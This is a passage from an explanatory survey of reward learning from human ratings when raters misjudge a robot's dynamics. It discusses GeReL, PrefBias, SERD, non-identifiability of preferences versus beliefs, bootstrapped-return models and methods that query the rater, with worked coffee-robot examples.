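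The drawback is that the standard rises as the robot improves. Once the robot takes the right action every time, that action's advantage is zero, so the rater praises it less even though it is still correct. A program that assumes a fixed standard can mistake the reduced praise for disapproval. MacGlashan and colleagues describe a real robot trained with TAMER that unlearned a behaviour for this reason.

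Rating the robot on its present skill can also be short-sighted. Suppose the robot in the risky-action example errs 60% of the time now but would err only 20% of the time after training. The rater values the risky action at −2 and rejects it, though it would be worth 6 after training. If the robot then stops choosing that action, it also loses the practice it needs to improve. COACH's guarantee doesn't rule this out, since always choosing the safe action may well be a local optimum.

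Raters who imagine an ideal robot avoid that problem. Knox and colleagues proved that an unlimited number of regret-based comparisons, covering every possible pair, identifies a reward function with the right optimal policies. Dandekar and colleagues agree that raters should imagine perfect behaviour if they can give unlimited, noiseless comparisons and the robot can carry out any policy. With few comparisons or a limited robot, that advice can backfire. For example, if training would reduce the error rate only to 55%, the risky action is worth −1, but a rater who imagines perfect behaviour still recommends it.

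More comparisons help partly because a mistake about the robot's later behaviour can cancel out. The rater who expects an error rate of 10% rates the risky action 8 points above the safe one. If also asked about the next move, the same rater judges the wrong move to be 18 points worse than the 8 points they expected. The two judgments add up to 8 − 18 = −10, and the robot does lose exactly 10 points by choosing the risky action and then the wrong move. A program that learns both advantages and trains the robot on their total therefore uses the right figure, however much the rater overestimates the robot's skill.

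This requires a rater with a correct belief about the dynamics, a learner that recovers the size of each advantage and not just their order, and feedback on the later steps. In the original decision problem, the rater compares only the first step, and the grid-world training method never adds up the advantages as rewards.

When a robot learns from one batch of stored comparisons, the rater's belief should ideally match what the robot will be able to do after training. Dandekar and colleagues recommend judging for the best policy that the robot can achieve within its limits. But that policy partly depends on the ratings. Over several rounds of training, a rater who expects a car to drive poorly along the edge may favour the detour, so the car gets little practice on the edge and stays poor at it. A more hopeful rater might have made the same car good at it, and both forecasts would have been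 correct. Defining the ideal belief by its results settles which rater to follow, namely the one whose forecast leads to the better car.

An ordinary rater has no way to work out what the car will be able to do after training. The engineers who trained it know the algorithm and have test results from earlier versions, so they can make a better forecast and pass it on to the raters. When feedback continues throughout training, the forecast matters less, and raters can probably judge the car as it drives today, as long as someone makes sure it still practises on the harder road.

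## GeReL: inferring the preference and the mistaken belief together

Raters may still misjudge a robot after an engineer has told them what it can do. A learning algorithm can allow for this by estimating the rater's belief along with their preference. Gong and Zhang built the first method that does this with ratings and called it GeReL, short for "Generalized Reward Learning with biased beliefs about domain dynamics". It deals only with beliefs about dynamics and assumes that the rater expects the robot to choose its actions well.

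### An earlier method for human demonstrations

The idea of estimating the preference and the belief together comes from inverse reinforcement learning. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016) proposed a method called SERD. It estimates the person's reward function, the person's belief about the dynamics, and the true dynamics by finding the values that make the recorded human demonstrations most probable. The person's choices are evidence about the reward and the belief, while the recorded outcomes are evidence about the true dynamics.

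This lets a program learn something about actions it has never seen. If people on their way to a goal keep walking around a forest, the program can infer that the forest is probably either unpleasant or hard to cross, even if no recording shows anyone entering it.

Herman and colleagues tested SERD on a map made from a satellite image, where a move succeeded 80% of the time on open ground and 30% of the time in the forest. SERD needed far fewer demonstrations than two competing methods to make good estimates, and it also did better when the researchers transferred what it had learned to a second map. But they assumed the simulated expert knew the true dynamics, so the test couldn't show whether SERD recognises a false belief.

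*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) did test false beliefs. Its method first learned what a simulated user believed about the dynamics, then passed this belief to a standard method for inverse reinforcement learning. The standard method learned accurate rewards from the user's misguided demonstrations only when it was given this belief. But learning the belief requires a task where the user's goal is already known. GeReL doesn't need the preference or the belief in advance, and it uses ratings of the robot's behaviour instead of human demonstrations.

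### What GeReL knows and what it has to find out

GeReL infers the reward weights $w$ and the rater's belief about the dynamics, $\hat T$, from the robot's demonstrations, the rater's score for each one, and the robot's true dynamics.

The inference makes little use of the true dynamics, because the predicted ratings depend on what the rater believes the dynamics to be. The robot needs the true dynamics to produce its demonstrations, which it does by acting at random. It would also need them to plan with the learned weights, so that it pursues the rater's preference without acting on the rater's mistaken belief.

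The umbrella example shows how a second unknown can help. A learner that was certain of the true spill chance couldn't fit both the umbrella runs and the runs with a covered walkway, so it estimated the penalty for a wet robot at 0.56. GeReL can also adjust the believed spill chance, and it fits both kinds of run exactly with a penalty of 4 and a believed chance of 0.7. It can infer what the rater wants from the walkway runs, and then what they believe from the umbrella runs. With the umbrella runs alone, GeReL couldn't distinguish this rater from a well-informed one who likes a wet robot, a problem that Gong and Zhang acknowledge.

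### The algorithm step by step

GeReL uses *variational inference* to approximate the *posterior*, which is the probability of each combination of weights and beliefs given the ratings. Calculating the posterior exactly would require summing over every possible combination and working out a whole policy for each one. Variational inference instead takes a simple kind of probability distribution and adjusts it until it is as close to the posterior as possible.

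GeReL uses a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean $\mu$ for the weights. Gong and Zhang fix its width in advance, so GeReL learns a best guess about the preference but not how certain to be about it.

GeReL models the rater's belief with a Dirichlet distribution for each state and action. This is a distribution over lists of probabilities, with one positive number $\alpha$ for each possible outcome. Suppose that using the umbrella can lead to a spill or no spill, with $\alpha$ values of 7 and 3. The best estimate is then that the rater puts the chance of a spill at 0.7, give or take about 0.14. With values of 70 and 30, the best estimate is the same, but the margin shrinks to about 0.05.

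GeReL then repeats these steps:

1. It draws a sample of imaginary raters from the current distributions. Each has a set of weights and a dynamics belief.
2. For each imaginary rater, it works out the policy that this rater would expect from the robot.
3. It compares the demonstrations with that policy and predicts the ratings, using the geometric-mean rule.
4. It scores each imaginary rater by how closely the predictions match the real ratings, allowing for Gaussian noise, and by how plausible the rater was to begin with.
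5. It moves $\mu$ and the $\alpha$ numbers towards the imaginary raters with the best scores.

The loop ends when the estimates settle or when GeReL reaches a maximum number of rounds.

The quantity that these steps increase is the *evidence lower bound*:

$$\mathcal{L}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(\Gamma, Z, w, \Theta) - \log q(w, \Theta)\right]$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the ratings, $Z$ the demonstrations, $\Theta$ the probabilities that make up the rater's belief, and $q$ GeReL's current distribution. The first term is high when $q$ gives high probability to weights and beliefs that explain the ratings and were plausible from the start. The second term is higher when $q$ is more spread out, which makes GeReL less likely to settle on a single explanation.

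$\mathcal{L}$ has this name because it can never exceed the logarithm of the "evidence", the probability that the model as a whole gives to the data. The gap between the two measures how far $q$ is from the posterior, so raising $\mathcal{L}$ brings $q$ closer.

To find out which way to move $\mu$, GeReL estimates the gradient, the direction in which $\mathcal{L}$ rises fastest:

$$\nabla_\mu \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{q(w)}\Big[\nabla_\mu \log q(w \mid \mu)\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{q(\Theta)}\left[\log p(\Gamma \mid Z, w, \Theta)\right] + \log p(w) - \log q(w \mid \mu)\Big)\Big]$$

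The first factor points from the current mean towards the sampled weights, and the large bracket is that sample's score. The formula for the $\alpha$ numbers has the same form.

GeReL estimates the gradient by averaging over a limited sample, so the estimate can be erratic. Suppose the width of the Gaussian is 1, and the score is −100 at the current mean and rises by 2 for every unit above it. The mean should go up. But if the two sampled weights are 1 and 0.5 above the mean, their scores are −98 and −99, and the estimate is (1 × −98 + 0.5 × −99)/2, or about −74, so GeReL would take a big step down.

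Gong and Zhang reduce this problem with a *control variate*, a quantity that averages to zero over many samples, so subtracting it doesn't change the long-run result. In this example, this amounts to subtracting the typical score of −100 from each score. The estimate becomes (1 × 2 + 0.5 × 1)/2 = 1.25, a modest step up. AdaGrad, a standard technique, then sets the size of each step based on earlier gradients.

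To keep the calculation manageable, GeReL treats the weights and the belief as independent in $q$, but errors in one can offset errors in the other. In the umbrella example, a cost of 4 with a believed spill chance of 0.7 fits as well as a cost of −2 with a chance of 0.1. Two independent distributions can't represent a choice between these pairs, so GeReL may settle on one without indicating that the other is possible.

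### Raters who confuse up and down

Gong and Zhang first tested GeReL with a simulated robot that could move up, down, left or right on a 7-by-7 grid. The reward of each square depended on how close it was to two corners, one that attracted the rater (with a weight of 5) and one that repelled them (with a weight of −5).

The simulated raters held one of two false beliefs. Some thought "up" and "down" were reversed. Others thought "up" moved the robot left, "down" moved it right, "left" moved it up and "right" moved it down.

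The researchers compared GeReL with three other methods: a variant of SERD that they had adapted to ratings, GeReL with the assumed belief fixed at the true dynamics, and standard maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, also with the true dynamics. The last method learned from simulated human demonstrations, which followed the policy that the misinformed rater thought best.

The table shows each method's errors, averaged over several runs, so lower numbers are better. The policy error measures how far off the method was in inferring what the rater expected the robot to do.

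| | Reward error | Belief error | Policy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up and down reversed** | | | |
| GeReL | 12.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| SERD variant | 16.43 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| GeReL with fixed belief | 26.72 | 0.56 | 1.46 |
| Maximum-entropy method | 23.32 | 0.56 | 1.68 |
| **All four directions wrong** | | | |
| GeReL | 12.61 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| SERD variant | 17.62 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| GeReL with fixed belief | 23.96 | 0.91 | 1.43 |
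| Maximum-entropy method | 28.02 | 0.91 | 1.55 |

With up and down reversed, the two methods that assumed the rater's belief was correct converged towards the opposite of the true reward. If the attractive corner is at the top, the rater thinks that "down" leads there and gives high ratings to runs with many "down" moves. A learner that uses the actual effect of "down" treats these as runs towards the bottom of the grid and infers that the rater prefers the bottom.

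These two methods never updated their estimate of the rater's belief, so their belief errors of 0.56 and 0.91 measure how wrong the raters were. GeReL eliminated about 90% of that error. Its reward error was still about half as large as theirs, which seems high given that its estimate of the belief was almost correct.

Some of the remaining reward error may be harmless, because the measure penalises a reward function that has the right pattern but the wrong scale. The best test would have been to train the robot on the learned rewards, using the true dynamics, and see how well it did, but Gong and Zhang measured only how well each method recovered the rater's wishes, beliefs and expectations.

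The SERD variant found the right pattern of rewards but was less accurate than GeReL. The researchers attribute this to its use of soft value iteration, which blurs the differences between good and bad states because it values a state more highly if it offers several good actions. For example, four actions worth 1 each make a state worth $1 + \ln 4$, or about 2.4, where ordinary value iteration gives 1.

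GeReL also had an advantage in the comparison because the simulated raters followed the rule it assumes. The simulation is therefore good evidence that the inference works if people rate this way, but not evidence that they do.

If people rate differently than GeReL assumes, it may infer a false belief that the rater doesn't hold. Suppose a rater knows that the spill chance is 0.1 but rates each run by its result, giving 4.76 to an umbrella run without a spill and 1 to a run with one. GeReL's rule ignores luck, so it has to predict the same rating for both runs, and its best prediction is the average, 2.88. If other demonstrations have shown that the rater takes off 4 points for a wet robot, GeReL will infer that the rater believes the spill chance is about 0.37.

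### The Coffee Robot study

Gong and Zhang then tested GeReL with real raters, using the full version of the coffee-delivery task. They recruited 40 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Half saw pictures of a humanoid robot and half saw a wheeled one, and both robots performed the same demonstrations. The researchers had set up the simulation so that the humanoid was less likely than the wheeled robot to spill coffee while using an umbrella.

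One extra demonstration consisted of random actions and should have received the lowest rating. The researchers excluded people who failed this check or finished in under three minutes, which left 12 in each group.

Before seeing any demonstrations, participants answered one question about their belief and one about their preference, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Question | Humanoid | Wheeled robot | p-value |
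|---|---|---|---|
| How much more likely is a spill if the robot uses an umbrella? | 3.58 | 2.92 | 0.047 |
| How much do you care about the robot being wet? | 3.67 | 2.83 | 0.027 |

People who saw the humanoid expected the umbrella to cause more trouble, contrary to the programmed truth. They also cared more about the robot getting wet.

Each participant then rated seven demonstrations (eight, according to Gong's later dissertation), which covered sunny and rainy days, runs with and without an umbrella, and runs with and without a spill. The researchers kept the number small so that people wouldn't learn too much about the robot while rating it. GeReL assumes that the rater's belief about the robot stays the same throughout. More demonstrations would provide more data, but would also give the rater more chances to revise that belief.

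The humanoid group gave low ratings to runs where the robot went out in the rain without an umbrella or took one on a sunny day. The wheeled-robot group gave fewer low ratings.

The researchers ran GeReL separately on each person's ratings. It generally inferred that the humanoid group thought spills were more likely and cared more about wetness than the wheeled-robot group, which matches the answers to both questions. When the researchers fixed the belief at the true dynamics, the method inferred that the wheeled-robot group cared more about wetness, the reverse of what people had said. The error is in the direction the umbrella example would predict, since the humanoid group expected more spills.

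This is the closest anyone has come to showing, with real people, a mistaken belief leading to a wrong inferred preference that is then corrected. But the evidence is thin, because all GeReL got right about the preference was which of two groups cared more, and a random guess would be right half the time. A stronger test would have compared the weight GeReL learned for each of the 24 people with that person's own answer, but the paper reports no such comparison.

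The differences between the groups are also uncertain. A common correction for testing two questions requires a p-value below 0.025, and neither question's p-value is that low. The researchers excluded 16 of the 40 participants, a large share for a study of this size.

Another weakness is that the study measures the true preference with a single survey question, and the answer may itself depend on a belief about the robot. *What Do You Want Me To Do?* (Gong, 2022) describes a waterproof delivery robot whose user wants it to stay under cover because they think the rain could damage it. Participants in the coffee study might have cared more about the humanoid getting wet for the same reason. The "preference" that GeReL recovered would then partly reflect another mistaken belief about the robot. Asking about spills and wetness beforehand may also have made participants pay more attention to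 them when rating.

### From a small grid to larger tasks

GeReL has a separate unknown distribution for every combination of state and action. The grid has 49 squares and four actions, which makes 196 distributions, each covering up to 49 possible next squares. A rater who confuses up and down has made one mistake, but GeReL has to infer it separately for each square.

The coffee task has six yes-or-no features, such as whether it is raining and whether the robot has coffee, which give 64 possible states. Each action therefore adds as many as 64 unknown distributions. Seven ratings provide little information about so many unknowns, so GeReL's initial assumptions must determine most of them. Listing all the states is impossible for a robot arm whose joints can take any angle.

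There are fewer unknowns to estimate if similar situations share them. In their satellite-map test, Herman and colleagues described movement on the whole map with 45 numbers by assuming that each action works the same way everywhere on open ground, and the same way everywhere in the forest. A rater's mistake about hardwood floors would probably apply to every hardwood floor, so this approach seems natural for household robots.

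Gong scaled the idea up in the dissertation with a method called PrefBias. It replaces the tables with two neural networks, one for the reward function and one for the rater's belief. Both are Bayesian, meaning each connection strength has a probability distribution instead of a single number. PrefBias also uses comparisons between short clips instead of ratings.

GeReL's initial guess about the rater's belief is a model of the true dynamics, which the robot learns by moving around. This assumes that people's beliefs are usually distorted versions of the truth. In a navigation task, starting from this model led to better estimates of both the belief and the reward than starting from a random guess.

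PrefBias also makes a different assumption about raters. It assumes that they choose clip 1 over clip 2 with probability $p(\tau_1)/(p(\tau_1) + p(\tau_2))$, where, for clips that start in the same state,

$$p(\tau) \propto \left(\prod_t \hat T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\right) \exp\left(\sum_t R(s_t, a_t)\right)$$

The exponential is the usual softmax on the total reward. The product is the probability of what happened in the clip, according to the rater's belief. Suppose two clips earn the same reward, but the rater gave the first outcome a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1. The formula predicts that the rater will choose the first clip 90% of the time because its outcome surprised them less.

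If the robot makes exactly the decision the rater wanted and then slips unexpectedly, the PrefBias rule penalises the slip but GeReL's rule does not. Gong offers no evidence that real people penalise surprises in this way.

Gong tested PrefBias on five simulated tasks with simulated raters. In one task, the robot could reach its goal through an icy corridor, which it handled well, or a sandy one, where it might get stuck. The rater believed the robot would have trouble on the ice instead. PEBBLE, a leading method that assumes raters have correct beliefs, taught the robot to take the sandy corridor. With 800 comparisons, PrefBias performed as well as a program trained directly on the true reward. At ten seconds each, those comparisons would take a person more than two hours.

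PrefBias also did better than PEBBLE with a simulated one-legged hopper and a running robot modelled on a cheetah, both of which moved less reliably than the rater thought. PEBBLE's hopper had a return of almost zero. PrefBias did much better, but its results varied widely. Neither method matched the program with the true reward when landing a spacecraft in a wind that the rater didn't know about.

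Unlike the GeReL experiments, these tests measured the robot's final performance, so they are better evidence that estimating the rater's belief improves the robot's behaviour. In both, the researcher specified the beliefs and rewards that the simulated raters acted on, which is a weakness.

Gong is less optimistic in another chapter of the dissertation, calling it "possible but impractical" to learn both models from feedback when a robot is meant to behave as people expect. Gong instead learns one function that combines people's wishes and beliefs. In a driving simulation, 12 of 14 participants expected a car to brake effectively on a sleety road. The combined function is easier to learn, but it can't separate a wish for the car to brake from a false belief that braking will work. Gong therefore had the car balance the combined function against a reward function based on people's stated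 priorities.

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, scaled up the approach behind SERD to simulated robots with many joints, estimating an expert's reward function and dynamics belief together. Their method beat the leading alternatives that learn from recorded demonstrations by humans or other experts. A setting called $\lambda$ controls how accurate the method assumes the expert's belief to be. Setting it to zero allows any belief, and raising it keeps the estimated belief closer to the recorded outcomes.

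Wei and colleagues found that the learned policies were most robust with a high $\lambda$. A high value suits experts who know their machine, but a misinformed rater needs a lower one, because a high $\lambda$ gives serious mistakes almost no probability. Their results show that a computer can estimate both the preference and the belief for complex robots, but not whether it can do so when the rater is badly wrong.

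Nobody appears to have tried GeReL or PrefBias on a physical robot. Gong lists this as a limitation, along with the added burden of learning two models at once and the assumption that people's beliefs don't change while they watch. GeReL also takes the robot's true dynamics as given, but on a real robot these would have to be estimated. An error in that estimate wouldn't affect how GeReL interprets the ratings, but the robot could act badly even after learning the preference correctly.

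## Other ways to separate preferences from beliefs, and what cannot be identified

GeReL needs ratings of varied demonstrations because no method can get more out of ratings than they contain. In the coffee example, a rater takes off $w$ points for a wet robot and 10 for a spill, and believes that the umbrella causes a spill with probability $p$. To them, the umbrella run is worth $-10p$ and the wet run $-w$. Their ratings of the two runs reveal only the difference:

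$$w - 10p = -3$$

One equation can't settle two unknowns, so very different raters give the same ratings:

| Cost of a wet robot ($w$) | Believed spill chance ($p$) | What the robot should do, given the true chance of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.7 | Take the umbrella |
| 1 | 0.4 | Either |
| −2 | 0.1 | Leave the umbrella behind |

The first row describes the actual rater. More ratings of the same two runs would only measure the −3 more precisely. Statisticians say that $w$ and $p$ are not *identifiable* from such data.

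### A comparison that leaves the belief out

The comparisons between the covered walkway and the open yard give a second equation. They don't involve the umbrella, so the difference in value is $w$, which is 4 based on the rater's answers. Substituting $w = 4$ into the first equation gives $p = 0.7$.

This works only if the rater has no false belief about the walkway. Suppose they think the roof leaks and keeps the robot dry only half the time. The difference is then 2 instead of 4, and a learner that assumes the roof always keeps the robot dry infers $w = 2$ and $p = 0.5$. Both estimates are wrong, though the robot will still take the umbrella.

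The calculation also assumes that the spill penalty is known to be 10. If the penalty is an unknown $c$, the two comparisons give $w = 4$ and $cp = 7$, which fits either a penalty of 10 with a believed spill chance of 0.7 or a penalty of 70 with a correct belief. A carefully chosen third comparison can separate these. If the choice is between a full cup and one that the robot has tipped out, a rater with a penalty of 10 will pick the full cup all but once in about 22,000 times, so the learner will hardly be able to tell that penalty from one of 70. A choice between one certain spill and two wet trips works better. With a penalty of 10, the difference is $c - 2w = 2$, so the rater picks the wet trips 88% of the time, a rate that the learner can estimate from a few hundred answers.

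### When the rater's reasoning is unknown too

So far, the learner has known how the rater turns wishes and beliefs into ratings. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined what happens without that knowledge. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's biases and false beliefs. The learner knows the person's policy perfectly and has to infer both the planner and the reward function from it.

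"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that every reward function is compatible with every policy, because for any reward, some planner produces the observed policy. Someone who delivers coffee might want it delivered. They might also want nothing and deliver it regardless, or want the coffee never to arrive and always choose the worst action by their own preferences. The same argument applies to ratings, since a rule that gives the umbrella run 0.24 and the wet run 4.76 whatever the rater prefers is compatible with any preference.

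A robot in this position also can't guarantee a small loss. Whatever it does, its loss under some possible reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simpler explanation, the usual remedy in science, doesn't help here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. A program that already describes someone's behaviour needs only a few more instructions to add "and they want exactly what they do", whereas a realistic account has to spell out the person's biases. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost no length, so the opposite preference is about as simple as the true one. This part of the argument is less firm than the proof, because program length depends on the programming language, and they have to assume a "reasonable" one.

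They conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people want or how they reason that observation alone can't supply.

Gong and Zhang reply that the result doesn't apply to GeReL. They write the ratings as $\Gamma = C(R, M)$, where $R$ is the reward function, $M$ is the rater's dynamics belief and $C$ is the process that combines them. If $C$ is unknown, any $R$ can fit the ratings with a suitable choice of $C$. GeReL fixes $C$ in advance, so the ratings limit which combinations of $R$ and $M$ are possible.

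That seems right, but it meets Armstrong and Mindermann's demand for a normative assumption more than it refutes them. The fixed rating rule is such an assumption, and the result gives no reason to think this rule is the correct one. Fixing the rule also does not solve the umbrella problem, since all three raters in the table follow the same rule. Gong and Zhang concede that non-identifiability remains and that having to learn the rater's belief makes it worse. They know of no remedy except starting assumptions that favour some explanations over others.

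Those starting assumptions can decide what the robot does. Suppose a learner has only the umbrella ratings, and starts with a bell curve for $w$ centred on 3 with a standard deviation of 2, and another for $p$ centred on the true value of 0.1. If the standard deviation for $p$ is 0.2, the learner ends up with $w = 0.5$ and $p = 0.35$, and the robot leaves the umbrella behind. If it is 0.4, the learner ends up with $w = 2$ and $p = 0.5$, and the robot takes it. The ratings are the same in both cases, and the only difference is how far the engineer thought a rater's belief might stray from the truth.

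### Learning the belief where the goal is known

We can also solve the umbrella equation for $p$ if we know $w$. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* applies this idea to people who operate a machine themselves. It uses their actions in tasks with a known reward function to infer the dynamics under which those actions would have been near-optimal.

One training task is not enough for the program to identify what a person believes about the controls. If someone always heads for the same target, anything they do is consistent with believing that every action leads straight there. Several tasks with different targets rule this out, because the same action can't lead straight to all of them. An experiment in a simulated grid used up to 49 targets, with 1,000 simulated human demonstrations for each. The program did well when the user had mixed up the controls in the same way everywhere, and less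 well when the mix-up varied from square to square.

In principle, the program could learn the belief without knowing the rewards, but the researchers found that this usually makes the problem too hard. They also tested a variant of SERD that learned the belief and the rewards at once. It beat random guessing but did much worse than learning the belief first.

They then had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. People played as if the game ran more slowly than it did. A program used this estimate of how players thought the game worked to replace each command with the one that would do what the player seemed to expect. Players landed successfully far more often and crashed less. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 out of 7.

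The estimate was useful, but it may not describe what the players believed. A player who knows the game's speed but reacts slowly also plays as if the game were slow. The assistance reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which might help players whatever they believed. The paper notes that people might also know the true dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the full one is too much work.

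The approach should carry over to raters, although the Lunar Lander study didn't test this. An engineer could ask a rater to score runs for an imaginary customer who takes off 10 points for a spill and 4 for a wet robot. If the umbrella run scores 3 points lower, the rater must believe that $p = 0.7$. The engineer then asks the rater to score the runs by their own preferences. If the umbrella run now scores only 1 point lower, the rater takes off 6 points for a wet robot. This assumes that people can score by someone else's preferences without mixing in their own, and that their belief doesn't change between the two ratings.

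### Giving the belief a term of its own

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, do without a known goal by changing the model of the rater. They assume that people judge a clip by its *bootstrapped return*:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)$$

The sum is the reward collected during the clip. $V(s_T)$ is the reward the rater expects to follow from the clip's final state, and it may be quite wrong. The learner fits $r$ and $V$ together, then trains the robot on $r$ alone.

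In one of their examples, the rater wants a robot on a grid to reach a treasure quickly. One clip ends at the left edge. A rater who thinks that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right will like this clip because the treasure seems close. A learner that assumes the rater judges clips by regret, and that correctly models the grid as not wrapping around, will infer that the rater values going left. If the learner assumes bootstrapped return instead, the mistake goes into $V$ and doesn't distort the inferred reward.

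Their *Alignment Theorem* states when this separation works. It has two axioms:

1. Some reward function captures what the rater wants over the whole future.
2. The rater prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine after it. The imagined future can be wrong, but it has to follow one fixed policy and one fixed set of dynamics.

If both hold, some pair $(r, V)$ reproduces all of the rater's preferences between clips, and in every such pair, $r$ ranks possible futures as the rater would. The rater's imagined future changes the learned reward only by adding the same constant everywhere.

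The second axiom also requires the rater to believe that the effects of a clip eventually wear off. That excludes an owner who thinks one wrong turn could leave the vacuum cleaner stuck for ever. The constant is harmless in a task that never ends, but it could matter in one that the robot can end early. If the constant lowers the reward for every step slightly, for example, ending early looks better than it should.

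Marklund and Van Roy tested the idea on a 5-by-5 grid with two simulated people who both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner. One knew that walls stop the robot, and the other thought it could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. They often disagreed about which clip was better, but the learner recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, with rewards ranging from 0 to 1. At ten seconds per comparison, that would take a person about 42 hours.

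The researchers had made the task harder by removing all pairs of clips that ended in the same square. When they instead used only such pairs, learning was faster, especially when the simulated person's expectations about the future were strong. The two values of $V$ cancel in these pairs, leaving only the reward.

The learner can more easily tell whether a clip earned an extra point if both clips end in the same state. Suppose instead that one clip's ending looks 8 points better to the rater. The rater picks that clip 99.97% of the time if it didn't earn the extra point and 99.99% of the time if it did, and these rates are almost impossible to tell apart. When both clips end in the same state, the rates are 50% and 73%.

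This protection depends on people really judging by bootstrapped return. Marklund and Van Roy worked out whether unlimited comparisons lead to the right reward function when the rater and the learner's model differ:

| How the rater chooses | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
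| Regret, false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return, any beliefs | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest of the three assumptions, but it fails for a misinformed rater who judges by regret, which is close to the rater Gong and Zhang have in mind. Suppose both runs in the umbrella example end at the office with a full cup and no further penalties to come. A rater who judges by bootstrapped return picks the umbrella run 98% of the time, whatever they believe about spills, but the misinformed rater who judges by regret picks it only 4.7% of the time. A learner that assumes bootstrapped return then wrongly infers that this rater likes the robot to get wet.

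To test which kind of rater is more common, researchers could give people false information about a robot and have them compare runs that end in the same state. If the false information still changed their answers, bootstrapped return would be the wrong model for those people.

### Asking the person

A robot can also ask the rater about what the ratings don't determine. In the umbrella example, it could ask how likely the rater thinks a spill is. If the rater answers $p$, then $w = 10p - 3$, so an error of 0.1 in the answer changes the estimate of $w$ by 1. The robot's choice is less sensitive, since it takes the umbrella for any answer above 0.4. The bigger worry is that the probability people state may differ from the one they use when rating.

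Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, developed a way for a robot to choose which questions to ask. They start from a reward function that the person has written for the robot, not from ratings. In their opening example, a robot can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and the person mixes them up. They use this example to prove that sometimes no reward function can both look right to the person and make the real robot do what the person wants.

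The example works only because the reward is given for pressing a switch. A reward of one point for reaching the safe state would suit both the person and the robot. This is a good reason to define rewards by results where possible, as Gong and Zhang do with features of the state.

Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm tries to infer the expectations behind the written reward function. It first computes the behaviour that would be best if the person's belief about the dynamics were true. The person can't have meant to forbid a state that this behaviour might visit, so they may want the robot to avoid only states that it never visits. Similarly, they may want the robot to reach only states that it always visits. The algorithm then searches for a policy that avoids all the states in the first group and reaches all those in the second under the true dynamics. If there is none, it queries the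 person about the states that cause the conflict, for example by asking whether the robot needs to avoid a particular state.

In five kinds of grid world with simulated users, the new algorithm needed between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average. The highest average was for a grid with 121 squares. A modified version of an older method, inverse reward design, asked no questions and violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. The new algorithm violated none, but it had been given the person's dynamics belief, which a robot usually lacks.

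*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses a different ambiguity with the same structure. A person guides a robot arm that is carrying a coffee cup across a table, and the arm passes a laptop at varying distances. The distances may vary because the person doesn't care about the laptop, or because they were too busy keeping the cup upright to pay attention to it. In the paper's model, a demonstration depends only on the product of how much the person cares about a feature and how much attention they pay to it. Demonstrations therefore can't separate the two, just as the coffee ratings gave only the product $cp$.

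The program looks for features that vary more across human demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them. It then names any such feature ("I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop") and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account.

Twelve people tried this with a real Franka arm. The robot named the feature in one condition, showed what it had learned so far in another, and just asked for more in a third. The learned reward improved by about 2% of the range between the best and worst trajectories when the robot named the feature, and became slightly worse in the other two conditions.

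Much of that benefit came from the analysis, which gave the new human demonstrations more weight as evidence about a feature when the robot had named it. Without the extra weight, the improvement disappeared. When all three conditions used the same weighting, the differences between them were no longer significant. Merker and colleagues also found no significant difference in workload, and equal numbers of people preferred watching the robot and being told.

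Still, people who only watched the robot often misjudged which feature it had failed to learn. Raters may therefore be unable to work out a robot's problem reliably from its behaviour. The robot always named the right feature by design, so the study doesn't show what happens when it asks about the wrong one.

### Noticing that nothing fits

Sometimes a learner can at least detect that none of its explanations fits well. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, studied people who push a robot arm to correct it. Suppose someone pushes the arm away from their body, but the robot's reward function has no feature for distance to people. The push also brings the arm closer to the table, so an ordinary learner infers that the person wants the arm lower.

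Their method compares the push with the smallest one that would have changed the known features in the same way:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\left(\lVert u_H \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2\right)}$$

Here $u_H$ is the actual push, $u^*$ is the smallest push that would have produced the same change, and $k$ is the number of dimensions in which the person can push. For an arm with seven joints, a push with a squared size of 10 gives a $\hat\beta$ of 3.5 if the squared size of $u^*$ is 9, and about 0.4 if it is 1. A low value means that the person pushed much harder than that change required, so they probably wanted something else. The robot then learns little or nothing from the push. In a user study with a real arm, this reduced unintended learning.

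The same idea could help with ratings, but only where the data can contradict the learner's assumptions, as the walkway comparisons do. Even then, the contradiction doesn't show which set of answers is unreliable. The learner gets $w = 4$ if it discards the umbrella data and $w = -2$ if it discards the walkway data.

If the engineer makes the modest assumption that people don't prefer wet robots, $w$ can't be below 0. A learner that assumes the rater's belief is correct must then predict that the rater will pick the umbrella run at least 27% of the time. The rater actually picks it 4.7% of the time, so the conflict is detectable even without the walkway.

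### Allowing for a limited error

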